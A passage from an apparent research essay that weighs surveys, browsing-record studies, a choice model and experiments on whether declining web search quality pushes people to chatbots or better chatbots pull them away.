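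The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording, because people who already use a product tend to think well of it. In the Eight Oh Two survey, 60% said that AI gives better and clearer answers than conventional search, and only 6% said it does worse. In June and July 2025, the research company Gartner surveyed 377 US consumers, a sample not limited to AI users as far as its summary shows. Only about a third thought chatbots were as effective as search engines for learning new information.

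Pew asked only people who don't use chatbots about their motives, and offered them five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, distrust of the accuracy of answers for 45%, not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29%, and fear of being judged by others for 3%. The list had no option for being satisfied with search. Some of the 60% may have been uninterested because Google already told them what they wanted to know. That would be useful evidence on whether worsening search pushes people to chatbots, but the responses don't show who they were.

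### Why a common complaint need not cause a switch

Suppose that 42% of a thousand people think search is becoming less useful, as in the Vox Media survey, and that half of the thousand use chatbots. If this opinion made no difference to chatbot use, 210 of the 420 people who hold it would use chatbots, as would 290 of the other 580. A pollster who questioned only those 500 chatbot users could correctly report that 42% of them think search is becoming less useful. But 42% of the people who don't use chatbots would think so too, so the figure wouldn't show that dissatisfaction with search leads people to chatbots.

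To find out whether complaints about search go together with switching to chatbots, a pollster has to compare chatbot use among people who complain and people who don't. Eight Oh Two could not do this because it surveyed only AI users. Vox Media asked the general population about both, but The Verge and Goodwin report the two results separately.

Even if people who complain about search did use chatbots more, that would not show that worsening search pushed them to switch. They may have started complaining after switching. Someone used to getting a single paragraph from ChatGPT may start to find ten links tiresome, even though the links are no worse than before. Respondents who agree that search is "becoming less useful" might also mean less useful than the alternatives, without thinking that search itself has changed. Age could also explain the correlation, if younger people are both quicker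 to try chatbots and more critical of search.

The two gardeners from the beginning would look the same in most of these surveys. The man who closed his third page of weedkiller advertisements would tick "too many ads". His neighbour with the shady garden might tick it too, since most people dislike advertisements, but she would have gone to the chatbot anyway. People also put up with services they complain about. Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* reports that search engines led chatbots on trust by more than 40 percentage points in YouGov's survey of 19 markets.

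Pollsters would do better to ask people about the last fact they looked up with a chatbot, whether they had tried a search engine first, and, if so, what went wrong. The answers would still depend on memory, but they would separate people who had just had a bad search from people who went straight to the chatbot.

### How often people name spam

The reason that recurs most often across independent surveys is that chatbots take less effort. People cited quick summaries in the Eight Oh Two survey, speed and clearer answers in the survey by Yazan and colleagues, and fewer pages and clicks in the British interviews. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that people who trusted AI answers in search stressed speed, convenience and the amount of information AI brings together. In a UK survey from November 2025 to March 2026 by DSIT, the government's science and technology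 department, the most commonly named benefit of AI was easier access to information or advice (47%). Curiosity and familiarity also recur, but mainly as reasons for first trying a chatbot.

The best-supported complaint about search is advertising. It appears in the Eight Oh Two and Vox Media surveys, and fewer ads appear in the academic survey as an advantage of ChatGPT. This advantage would shrink if chatbots carried more advertising.

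None of these surveys gives a figure for spam itself. The closest is the 28% of Eight Oh Two's respondents who named repetitive or low-quality information, the least common of the four frustrations listed. That answer could refer to affiliate pages, machine-written text or dull articles by honest writers. The figure might also be too low, because padded pages written to rank high can lead to the other complaints too. Such pages carry advertisements, bury the answer and make readers go back for another link. Someone who has read several of them may remember only that searching took too long, and tell a pollster that chatbots are faster.

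## What browsing records show about searches moving to chatbots

Browsing records can be used to measure how often people search without relying on their memory or on how a pollster words a question. Comscore, a company that tracks web use, logs the pages that load on volunteers' computers, and three research teams have used its records to compare how often households search before and after they start using a chatbot. Together, their results suggest that people search less after they start using chatbots, though the fall takes some months to appear. It is much harder to tell from the records why they search less.

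A browsing log shows what someone searched for on Google, because the address of the results page contains the query, but it shows only that they visited ChatGPT, not what they typed there. The three studies also measure searches on desktop computers only, so a household that switches from searching on a laptop to searching on a phone appears to search less.

### The first year of ChatGPT

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, studied 2,041 households that began using chatbots at different times between December 2022 and December 2023. They selected people who were active online in every month from November 2022 to October 2023, and counted someone as an adopter from the first of three weeks in a row with at least one chatbot visit.

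How much people search also varies with school terms, holidays and big news stories, so simply comparing a household's searches before and after it adopts a chatbot would mislead. Padilla and colleagues therefore compared each household with others that had not yet adopted a chatbot but later would. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose Ana starts using ChatGPT in February and Ben starts in September. Between January and June, Ana's searches fall from 35 a week to 30, while Ben's rise from 35 to 37. If Ana's searches would otherwise have risen to 37 as well, the estimated change is seven fewer searches a week. Ben is a better comparison than someone who never adopts a chatbot, because that person may be much less like Ana.

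Padilla and colleagues found that households' searches on conventional engines fell slowly. From about 20 weeks after adoption, they made over 20% fewer than before. The paper suggests that people needed this time to learn what chatbots were good for. Searches for information fell, including those phrased as questions, but searches for a single brand name did not, presumably because people who type a company's name into Google usually want its website. Visits to email, shopping and news sites also held steady, so the adopters had not simply started spending less time at their computers.

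Nearly all the chatbots of 2023 answered from training alone, without retrieving web pages, so people were replacing searches with a tool that could not look anything up. The 20% fall is therefore best read as a description of that period. Bevendorff and colleagues found that Google's product results improved somewhat in roughly the same year. Product searches are only one kind of search, but the timing makes it harder to attribute the fall to a sudden decline in Google's results.

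### A rise before the fall

In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) followed 4,394 people who started using chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024. These people searched more around the time they adopted chatbots, then gradually less. The number of different websites they visited also rose, and stayed higher. The researchers concluded that chatbots can complement search.

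However, Gholami and colleagues' records end 12 weeks after adoption, well before Padilla and colleagues found the full decline. The estimates also become noisy from about the eighth week. Gholami and colleagues say the estimates make it hard to claim that chatbots caused any change in searching.

Compared with their own weeks without a chatbot visit, people made about 6.6 more searches in a week with one visit. Somebody planning a move to another city will use both Google and ChatGPT more that week, so the difference doesn't mean that using one tool causes people to use the other.

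Shi and colleagues found both the early rise and the later fall in the same households. Their records cover October 2024 to July 2025, when ChatGPT could already retrieve web pages. They include 45,386 households that were active in every month, but the results on adoption come from only 1,008 of these households, which began using ChatGPT regularly during the period and had at least four weeks of earlier records. Before adoption, these 1,008 households made about 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo. The table shows the estimated change in weekly searches relative to households that had not yet adopted ChatGPT.

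| Weeks since adoption | All adopters | Adopted before 5 February 2025 | Adopted on or after 5 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | +8.8 | +13.0 | +6.2 |
| 4–19 | −5.7 | −0.5 | −14.8 |
| 20–30 | −13.8 | −13.7 | not reported |

The fall of 13.8 searches in weeks 20–30 equals about 39% of the earlier level. This estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly 13% to 65%. It also comes almost entirely from the 366 households that started using ChatGPT before February, because few of the others had been using it for 20 weeks when the records ended.

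The date in the table matters because from 5 February anyone could use ChatGPT's web search without an account. Searches fell sooner among households that adopted after that date, which fits the idea that a chatbot replaces more searches once it can look things up. But the later adopters also started in a different season, and those with the longest records weigh heavily in the result. When Shi and colleagues included only the 54 later adopters they could follow for the full 19 weeks, the gap between the two groups shrank from 12.8 to 7.5 searches a week and was no longer statistically significant.

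The main weakness of all these comparisons is that households choose when to adopt. Ana may have started using ChatGPT in February because she had begun a course, and searched less in June because the course had ended. Ben wasn't taking a course, so his searches would be a poor guide to what Ana would have done without ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues tested whether adopters and later adopters were already diverging before adoption and found no clear sign of it. That makes the problem less likely, but it can't rule out a change that happened in the same week a household adopted the chatbot. The early rise in searches suggests that such a change did happen in some households.

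Shi and colleagues count every results page that loads, so reloading a page or rewording a search adds to the total. A household's count could therefore fall without the household looking up fewer things.

### The day ChatGPT opened its web search to everyone

Shi and colleagues made a second comparison to avoid the problem of timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT Search, which retrieves web pages, to paying subscribers on 31 October 2024 and to free users with an account on 16 December. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI dropped the account requirement, so households that had been using ChatGPT anonymously gained the feature on a date they had not chosen. Shi and colleagues compared 945 of these households with 429 that had used Gemini but not ChatGPT, from 18 weeks before the change to 25 weeks after it.

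ChatGPT use rose by about 0.12 sessions a week per household, relative to the Gemini users. A session is one conversation, and a new session begins if the user returns after more than an hour. The estimated overall change in conventional searches was zero, with a margin of error of nearly four searches a week in either direction.

Shi and colleagues then divided the households by how much they had searched before. Those that had made up to 18.5 searches a week made 3.7 fewer afterwards, a fall of 35.8%. The heavier searchers made 2.9 more, but that estimate is so imprecise that the true change could have been a fall. The results may differ because the two groups searched for different things. The heavier searchers more often used Google to get to social media, and a chatbot can't replace watching a YouTube video. The lighter searchers more often went to online tools whose work ChatGPT can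 do, such as Microsoft's maths solver.

This result needs more caution than the overall one. Shi and colleagues chose the split and their statistical method after trying alternatives, and they call the inference exploratory. The drop in searches is also oddly large compared with the rise in ChatGPT use. Lighter searchers made 3.7 fewer searches a week but added only 0.11 ChatGPT sessions, or about 34 fewer searches for each extra session. This may partly be because one conversation can contain many questions, and one question can take several searches. Conversations that people would have had anyway may also have started to replace searches once ChatGPT could consult the web. The logs also seem to miss many conversations held without an account, which are the ones that matter here. Even so, a ratio of 34 to 1 is hard to explain as people simply replacing searches with ChatGPT.

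Gemini users are also an imperfect comparison. If Gemini was replacing some of their searches in 2025 too, the subtraction would hide part of ChatGPT's effect. The second comparison also gives no usable answer for factual questions. The closest category is visits from search engines to reference sites, which appeared to fall by 39.5%. But the two groups had already diverged on this measure before February, and an alternative method estimated a 1.5% rise.

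In mid-2026, Search Engine Journal reported an earlier estimate from this project, that households with access to ChatGPT Search made 9.4% fewer conventional searches and that the gap grew the longer they had it. The version of 12 November 2026 replaces that estimate with the results above, which show no detectable fall for the households as a whole and a fall of about a third among the lighter searchers.

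### What people do after asking

Shi and colleagues also found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries led to a visit to another website. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it to an outside site, compared with 9.6% of those that used Google.

The two percentages use different units, since a ChatGPT session can contain several questions and a Google query is only one. Counting single messages makes the difference larger, because in July 2025 a visit followed 1.3% of messages from logged-in users. However, many ChatGPT sessions involve tasks that don't require a website, such as drafting a letter. The gap was no smaller, at 29 percentage points, when Shi and colleagues compared the two services within the same household and allowed for differences between weeks. ChatGPT's rate rose during the period, from about 2.6% of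 sessions in the first month to a peak near 6.7%.

ChatGPT also sends visitors to different kinds of sites than Google does. The share of its visits that goes to sites funded mainly by advertising is 27.5 percentage points smaller than Google's, and the share that goes to reference sites is 13.1 points larger. These categories reflect how sites earn money, not how good they are. SEO spam depends on advertising and commissions, but the advertising group also includes respectable news sites and large social networks, so its smaller share doesn't show that chatbots steer people away from spam. The difference matters more for publishers' income.

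A session without a click could mean that the answer was good enough or that the user gave up. It could also mean that the user went to Google next, because Shi and colleagues don't count visits to search engines. In US browsing records from October 2024 to February 2026, 21.6% of the visits that started from ChatGPT went to Google, according to a Semrush study that Goodwin reports in *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google*. Semrush, a marketing software company, owns the site that published the article.

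People also use chatbots and search engines close together. Shi and colleagues found that in 79% of ChatGPT sessions, the user visited a conventional search engine within half an hour before or after. Only 3% of Google sessions had a chatbot visit close in time. This difference is partly because Google is used so much more, but the pattern fits the British interviews, in which people chose between tools from one question to the next.

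### How much searching there is in total

Household studies follow at most a few thousand chatbot adopters. Total search and chatbot volumes should show whether these adopters' habits have changed the whole market, but the companies that publish the totals count different things.

*ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, as saying that ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached roughly one-fifth of Google's. Fry also said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in two months. Schwartz found the claim surprising because Google says its search volume is at an all-time high. OpenAI's figure leaves out questions that ChatGPT answers from training. Shi and colleagues also note that the original news report does not give the source of the figure for Google.

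By a rough calculation, the claim implies about three times as many ChatGPT requests as Ahrefs reports. Ahrefs cites a Google figure from January 2025 of over 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. One-fifth of that is about 2.7 billion. In the Semrush study that Goodwin describes, ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5% of queries, so 2.7 billion web searches a day would mean nearly 8 billion requests. Ahrefs puts ChatGPT's daily requests in July 2025 at about 2.5 billion.

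Requests would therefore have had to triple in sixteen months. Yet EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that sessions on six leading chatbots rose by only 37% in the year to September 2026, to 76 billion a month. Conversations may have grown longer, or ChatGPT may now search the web for a larger share of requests than it did in the American records. If ChatGPT does search more often, part of the rise in OpenAI's figure would come from that change and not from people moving more of their questions to chatbots.

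Southern (2026) writes in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* that the report with the figure of 76 billion monthly AI sessions no longer compares chatbots with search engines, because its publisher can't do so reliably.

Counts of users have a different fault, which is that they don't show whether people search less often. Someone who goes from forty searches a week to two is still counted as a Google user. Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?* reports that 95% of ChatGPT's users also used Google in both September 2025 and May 2026, although visits to AI services had grown by 70% in a year. Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, takes this as proof that AI is not replacing search. As Search Engine Journal explains, this overlap counts people while the household studies count queries, so the overlap can stay the same while the number of queries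 falls.

Google users are much less likely to visit ChatGPT than ChatGPT users are to visit Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost All ChatGPT Users Also Use Google* (2025) reports Similarweb data showing that 14.3% of Google's users visited ChatGPT in August 2025. The share was 1.6% in December 2022, according to Similarweb data that the marketing firm Stan Ventures reproduces, and still about 14% in February 2026.

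This smaller share helps explain how adopters can search much less while Google's total keeps growing. If those 14% had searched as much as everyone else and then all cut their searches by 39%, as the regular users in the study by Shi and colleagues did, Google's volume would fall by 5.5%. A few more searches from the other 86% would make up for that. The true loss is probably smaller, since many ChatGPT visitors use it only occasionally.

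In February 2024 Gartner forecast that conventional search volume would fall by 25% by 2026 as people turned to chatbots. With 2026 nearly over, Google reports a record number of searches. Google has an interest in saying so, and its count may include questions put to AI Mode, which Gartner probably would not have counted as conventional search. Still, if regular chatbot users cut their searches by 39%, they would have to make up about 64% of searchers for the total to fall by 25%. The overlap figures are all well below that share.

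### Why the same records fit both push and pull

None of this shows that bad search results drove anyone away. The household comparisons estimate what happens after a household takes up a chatbot, and they can't be used to tell why it did so. Ana and Ben both used Google, so if its results got worse in March, both would have had a reason to search less. Subtracting Ben's change from Ana's would remove that effect.

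The opening of ChatGPT's web search in February 2025 comes closer, because OpenAI improved the chatbot on a known date and Google's results did not get worse for the ChatGPT households alone. If the fall among lighter searchers is real, it is an example of pull, in which a better chatbot draws people away from search. These records contain no matching case in which search got worse for only some households, so researchers have had to create one in experiments.

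A small model shows why counts of searches and chatbot questions can't settle the matter. Economists often use a logit model to describe how people choose among several options. Each option has a value, V, and the share of occasions on which people choose it is

e^V of that option ÷ the sum of e^V over all the options,

where e is about 2.718. Options with a low value still get some use, because people and their questions differ. Somebody who wonders about something can search, ask a chatbot or not bother to ask. Give searching a value of 2 and the other two a value of 0. These numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from data. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, people search on 7.39 ÷ 9.39, or 78.7%, of occasions.

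In this example, push means search getting worse, with its value dropping from 2 to 1, while pull means the chatbot getting better, with its value rising from 0 to 1 and search staying the same.

| | At the start | Push: search falls to 1 | Pull: chatbot rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasions when people search | 78.7% | 57.6% | 66.5% |
| Occasions when people ask a chatbot | 10.7% | 21.2% | 24.5% |
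| Occasions when people don't ask | 10.7% | 21.2% | 9.0% |
| Share of questions asked at all | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot's share of the questions asked | 11.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |

The chatbot's share of questions rises from 11.9% to 26.9% in both cases. This is because the ratio of chatbot questions to searches in this model depends only on the difference between the two values, which shrinks from 2 to 1 each time. An analyst who saw only the rise in ChatGPT's share could not tell whether Google had gotten worse or ChatGPT had gotten better.

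Push and pull do differ in how often people ask a question at all. Under push, the share of occasions on which they ask falls from 89.3% to 78.8%, because some people who give up on search don't ask anywhere else. Under pull, it rises from 89.3% to 91.0%, because people ask the better chatbot questions they wouldn't have bothered to type into Google.

Total usage looks more like chatbots attracting people than worse search pushing them away. Google reports record search volume, and chatbot use has also grown quickly. If worse search were the only change, the model would predict fewer questions overall.

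But a growing total doesn't rule out push as a second cause. If the value of search fell by 0.5 while that of the chatbot rose by 1.4, the share of questions asked would rise from 89.3% to 89.5%, and the chatbot would take nearly half of those questions. The total alone wouldn't show that search had become worse. It can also grow for reasons unrelated to either tool, such as more people coming online.

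The model's prediction for push also depends on the strong logit assumption that when search gets worse, the people who leave it move to the other options in proportion to how popular those options already were. Here the chatbot and not asking start out equally popular, so half the lost searches disappear from the total. But a father who wants to know whether a medicine is safe for his child will still want an answer when Google's first page is full of advertisements. If nearly everybody who left search went to a chatbot, the total would hardly fall under push, and this test would be much weaker.

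Google's count of searches is an uncertain measure of how many questions people have. Someone who gets poor results may reword the query and try again, so one question can become several searches. Worse results could therefore raise Google's search volume for a while and account for part of its record volume.

More detailed records might separate the two causes by showing what people did just before they turned to a chatbot. Gholami and colleagues collected such records from 308 Americans who had installed software that saved the pages they saw, including their chatbot conversations. In some browsing sessions, people used both search and a chatbot, switching from one to the other and not going back. 60% of these switches were from search to a chatbot, and the other 40% were the reverse.

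People who were fed up with their search results would leave this pattern, but so would people who found a long document through Google and took it to ChatGPT for a summary. Summarising made up about 24% of the informational requests in these conversations, and requests to explain something made up about 60%. Plain factual questions made up only 4.3%, so most of what this group asked chatbots was not the simple fact lookup that complaints about spam usually concern.

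The study recruited participants mainly through Facebook advertisements and excluded people who already used ad-blocking software, who may be the most easily annoyed by cluttered pages. The wider project randomly assigns participants to have advertisements blocked, to have tracking limited or to browse as usual, but Gholami and colleagues did not use these groups in their analysis of chatbots. If the people whose advertisements were blocked turned to chatbots less often than the other participants, that would be direct evidence that advertising pushes people away from search.

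## What experiments show about the choice between search and chatbots

If bad search results drive people away, people who are given worse results should leave more often than everyone else. Google once made its results worse to see how people would react, and a group of economists did something similar to Bing. People reacted less than the complaints about search would suggest.

### Google's test of worse results

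In 2020 Google deliberately lowered the quality of its search results for about three months, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's antitrust opinion in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024). Google weakened some large components of its ranking software, including the one that handles synonyms, to test a fall of one point on its internal quality scale. Nayak, a Google witness, testified that removing Wikipedia from the index altogether would lower the score by only about half a point.

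Worldwide search revenue fell by only 0.66–0.99%. The court concludes in paragraph 134 that "significant quality depreciation by Google would not result in a significant loss of revenues". Still, Google took in over $162 billion from search and some related services in 2022, so a loss of that size would be between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion a year.

Revenue is a poor measure of how many people leave Google. Google earns money when people click on ads, and few companies pay to appear beside a question about when the Suez Canal opened, so people could take many such questions elsewhere without much effect on its revenue. Poor results may also lead people to search again and see more ads, or to click on an ad because the organic results don't help. Three months may also have been too short to show people leaving, since habits change slowly. Padilla and colleagues did not see the full drop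 in searching until about 20 weeks after households started using chatbots.

The court treated the test as evidence of monopoly power, reasoning that only a company with captive users can let quality fall without worrying that they will leave. If that is why revenue held up, the result is a poor guide to 2026, because nobody in 2020 could ask ChatGPT instead. But if people don't care much about moderate differences in quality, they would be slow to leave for a chatbot too. Nayak added that the effect might not stay proportional, and that if Google made search much worse it "might actually lose a lot more traffic".

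### Paying people to try Bing

To tell captive users from indifferent ones, it helps to give people an easy way out. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited 2,354 people who used the internet on desktop computers, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. A browser extension recorded their searches for about two and a half months. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three treatments:

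- **Active choice.** People said which search engine they wanted as their default and got help setting it up. Only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing.
- **Paid trial.** People could earn money, usually $10, by changing their default for 14 days, and then chose freely. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% switched to Bing, and 33% of those who switched decided to stay.
- **Default change.** People could earn $10 by changing their default for two days, after which the researchers gave them no further instructions. 81% of Google users accepted. Two months later, Bing still had a 46% share among them.

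The 33% applies only to people who were willing to try Bing for money, and they may have cared less about Google to begin with. Since 58% of those offered $10 switched, the 33% amounts to about 19% of everyone who received that offer. The 1.2% should be compared with this 19%, because the offers were assigned at random.

For some Google users in the $10 trial, the browser extension made Bing worse by reversing the order of the organic results on each page. These users rated Bing's relevance and overall quality significantly lower, but its market share was only 3.4 percentage points lower with the reversed results, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For other participants, the extension removed most of the advertisements from Bing's results pages. In a model of search engine choice that Allcott and colleagues fitted to the data, neither the quality of results nor the number of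 advertisements had an effect distinguishable from zero.

This is some evidence against the push explanation, though not strong evidence, because people did not leave poor results for Google, a familiar alternative. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true loss could have been as large as nine points. By a rough calculation, an experiment this precise can reliably detect only effects of about eight points or more, and detecting an effect of two points would take about sixteen times as many people. Reversing the results also differs from adding spam, because the good pages were still at the bottom for anyone who scrolled down.

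The participants were better educated and better paid than the average American, and all of them take online surveys. Microsoft supplied data from Bing, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had been a litigation consultant for Google.

### Inattention and mistaken beliefs

Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, meaning they stay with the default search engine even if they would strongly prefer another. Among the people who kept using Bing after the two-day change of default, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back.

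Inattention should weaken any push from worsening search toward chatbots. If Google's results became so bad that 500 users would be better off elsewhere, but 34% of them never considered changing, only 330 would leave. The 34% estimate is for default search engines and may be too high for chatbots, because a person can ask ChatGPT a question without changing a setting and go back to Google for the next one.

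People also had mistaken beliefs about quality. After trying Bing, Google users rated it 0.6 standard deviations higher. Of those who actively chose to keep it, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. They had avoided Bing because of their beliefs about it, which most had little experience to correct. The choice model used earlier for searches and chatbot questions would therefore have to use the value people think each option has.

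People could also leave search even if Google's results hadn't declined and they had no complaints about them. Most of the British chatbot users interviewed in 2025 first tried an assistant out of curiosity. They may then have found ChatGPT better than they expected, as happened with people who were paid $10 to try Bing.

A bad search could also get someone to try a chatbot. The man who closed his third page of weedkiller advertisements might open ChatGPT for the first time, like the answer and keep using it for years, even if Google's results were excellent from the next day on. Push would then explain his first use of the chatbot, but he would keep using it because of pull.

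Small triggers of this kind could matter because many people only weakly prefer one search engine to another. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%. But offering $25 raised it only to 74%, so about a quarter had strong reasons or habits for staying with Google.

### Teachers with little use for web search

In some places web search works poorly for reasons that have little to do with spam. Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, studied 469 teachers and head teachers in Sierra Leone who had access to a chatbot through WhatsApp. They sent it 40,350 queries over 17 months. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with instructions to use simple language and to allow for classrooms with few resources. In 69% of the conversations, teachers wanted facts or explanations of concepts, which people elsewhere commonly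 look up on Google.

The researchers took a random eighth of the questions that opened a conversation and searched for them on the Sierra Leonean version of Google, using software that imitated a local phone. They saved the first five results for each question. Only 2.2% of the results were on Sierra Leonean domains, and 86% were on American ones. The study did not randomly assign teachers to search or chat.

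Opening one of these pages used an average of 2,499 kilobytes of data, about 3,100 times the 0.80 kilobytes used by a chatbot answer. Advertisements, images and code account for much of the difference, but the pages also had far more text. At local prices, the data for opening a thousand pages cost $2.41. A thousand chatbot answers cost $30.70 in early 2022 and $0.30 in 2024. Almost all of that $0.30 was for computing, since the data cost less than a tenth of a cent.

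Björkegren and colleagues recruited 25 teachers from around the world to rate responses without knowing the source. Each teacher saw ten questions, each paired with either the chatbot's answer or the text of one search result picked at random from the top five. On a five-point scale, the chatbot's answers scored 1.23 points higher for relevance and 1.12 points higher for helpfulness. The teachers thought 10% of the chatbot's answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 31% of the search results. The researchers confirmed that at least three of the chatbot's 100 answers were false, including one that stated that English has no two-letter words and then listed some. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, answered all three questions correctly.

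The comparison puts search at a disadvantage, because people who search open the page that seems most likely to help, not a random result. For 74% of the questions, at least one of the five results contained most of the main ideas in the chatbot's answer. Some raters also marked a page as inaccurate when it only failed to answer the question. But opening several pages to find the right one is slow and expensive on a phone in Sierra Leone.

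In a survey of 146 teachers from a network of nonprofit schools, the researchers asked why they used the chatbot instead of web search:

| Reason | Share of teachers |
|---|---|
| It gives a useful answer right away | 85% |
| It is more concise | 78% |
| It is more trustworthy | 72% |
| It creates content they can't find on the web | 66% |
| It works better with their internet access | 65% |

When asked for reasons to use search instead, only 45% gave any. Like the surveys of AI users in richer countries, this one covered people who already had the chatbot and who picked their reasons from a list. The 72% also measures teachers' trust in the chatbot, not its accuracy.

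The teachers' experience shows that a chatbot can meet needs that bad search leaves unmet, but few of them were abandoning search. Only 25% used web search for their teaching at least once a month, and five of the 146 said they had given it up for the chatbot. The median teacher sent the chatbot only about three queries a month, and the share using it in a given month fell from 70% in the first month to roughly 25% in the seventeenth.

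### The same tasks with search and with a chatbot

Other researchers have given people identical tasks and assigned them a tool to use. These experiments test how well each tool works and whether chatbots have an advantage that could attract people even if search stayed the same.

In spring 2023, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 Americans to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025). The better car had more cargo space for its length, so every task had a correct answer. Participants used either a search engine built on Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered from its training data and couldn't hold a conversation. The researchers chose the last of the five tasks because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong by mixing up one car's cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down.

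| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct choices, last task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The difference in accuracy on the first four tasks was not statistically significant. The tool saved time partly because people could ask it the whole question at once, while those with the search engine tended to look up one car or one measurement at a time. On the last task, more than half of the people with the GPT-3.5 tool chose the wrong car, yet they rated its results as reliable as the other group rated the search engine's. This shows that people can be very satisfied with a tool that has just misled them. Spatharioti and colleagues picked that task to produce errors with an early model,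 so the 47% accuracy rate doesn't indicate how accurate current chatbots are.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *A New Era of Online Search?* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), a representative sample of 1,526 Americans did practical search tasks with either ChatGPT or Google. The people with ChatGPT were faster and more likely to find the correct solution, yet participants said they preferred Google. How much they liked ChatGPT also depended more on their personality. The result suggests that people don't always move to the tool that serves them better. Habit might explain the preference, or a wish to see several sources before deciding.

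People who used ChatGPT also relied less on other websites. In October 2025, the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, which lists the paper by Kaiser and colleagues among its publications, reported on an experiment on product research. It found that 88% of the people who used ChatGPT visited no outside website, compared with 27% of those who used Google.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, compared ordinary Bing with Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI search. People made less effort with Bing Chat, had a better experience and found it no less credible. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), summarizing the study in *The Decision to Verify*, add that people were more satisfied with Bing Chat on all 24 tasks and felt more successful with it, though they didn't perform better. Bing Chat is part of Bing, so its advantage probably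 came from giving a written answer rather than from finding better pages.

Smaller studies also suggest that chatbots take less effort than search. In *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025), people who used Copilot (formerly Bing Chat) read fewer documents and spent a smaller share of their time browsing. One participant said that with ordinary Bing "I felt tired after even looking for an overview or one aspect". In *From Search to Dialogue* (2026), 120 people did learning tasks with both ChatGPT and Google and rated ChatGPT higher for experience and satisfaction. *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023) found that people spent less time on every task with ChatGPT. Better-educated people did better than others with Google, but not with ChatGPT.

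People can also learn less when a chatbot saves them the effort of searching. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in all. The results support the theory that people gain shallower knowledge from an AI summary than from web search, even when the main facts are the same, because they no longer find and combine the sources themselves. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know when the Suez Canal opened, but it matters more to a patient trying to understand a disease.

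Chatbots therefore do seem to attract people in their own right, mainly because they save effort. But these comparisons also include the effect of bad web pages. A person who takes 3.4 minutes with a search engine may lose some of that time to padded pages and pop-ups, and the published results don't separate that loss from the time the search would take on a cleaner web.

### A catalogue without spam

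*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) avoids this problem by giving every participant the same clean information. The researchers collected several thousand New York events from Ticketmaster and asked residents of New York and New Jersey to find the one they would most like to attend. A few participants could win real tickets to their chosen event, so everyone had a reason to choose carefully.

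One group of participants chose an event using menus for date and type and a simple search box. A second group could only chat with a language model that drew on the same catalogue. A third group had the menus plus a search box powered by a language model. Allu and Kagan then measured how much money the chosen event was worth to each participant, using a method that rewards honest answers.

People who could only chat did worst. Those with menus valued their chosen events 12% more than they did, and those with both tools 22% more, though the difference between the menu group and the group with both tools was not statistically significant. Sessions with chat alone also took 26% longer, and people were less satisfied with both the search and the result. Replacing the older GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 made no difference.

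Allu and Kagan give two explanations. Without a menu, people asked for what they imagined was in the catalogue, so they searched too narrowly or wanted things that weren't there. They also put their effort into writing requests and then often picked one of the first suggestions.

This only slightly weakens the case that chatbots pull people away from search for factual questions, because chat did worse mainly when people were browsing for ideas. People who wanted a particular artist, venue or team did just as well with chat as with the menus, and looking up a fact is closer to that kind of search. Since they did no better with chat, a chatbot may have little advantage when the information is clean and well organised.

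### The experiment that would test push

None of these experiments varied how much spam people saw in their search results and recorded whether they then turned to a chatbot. Allcott and colleagues made results worse but studied the choice between two search engines. The task experiments included chatbots, but the researchers decided who used them.

Researchers could adapt the browser extension that reversed Bing's results so that it hides known spam sites and review farms from Google's results for a random half of participants. They would then count all participants' visits to ChatGPT and other chatbots for at least six months, because habits change slowly. If spam pushes people to chatbots, the half with cleaner results should use chatbots less often. The experiment would need many participants, because hiding affiliate spam would probably leave many pages of factual results unchanged.

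A third group could keep the usual results but see each page without pop-ups and advertisements, which would help separate the effect of clutter from that of spam.

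## What studies of training data show about spam and machine-written text

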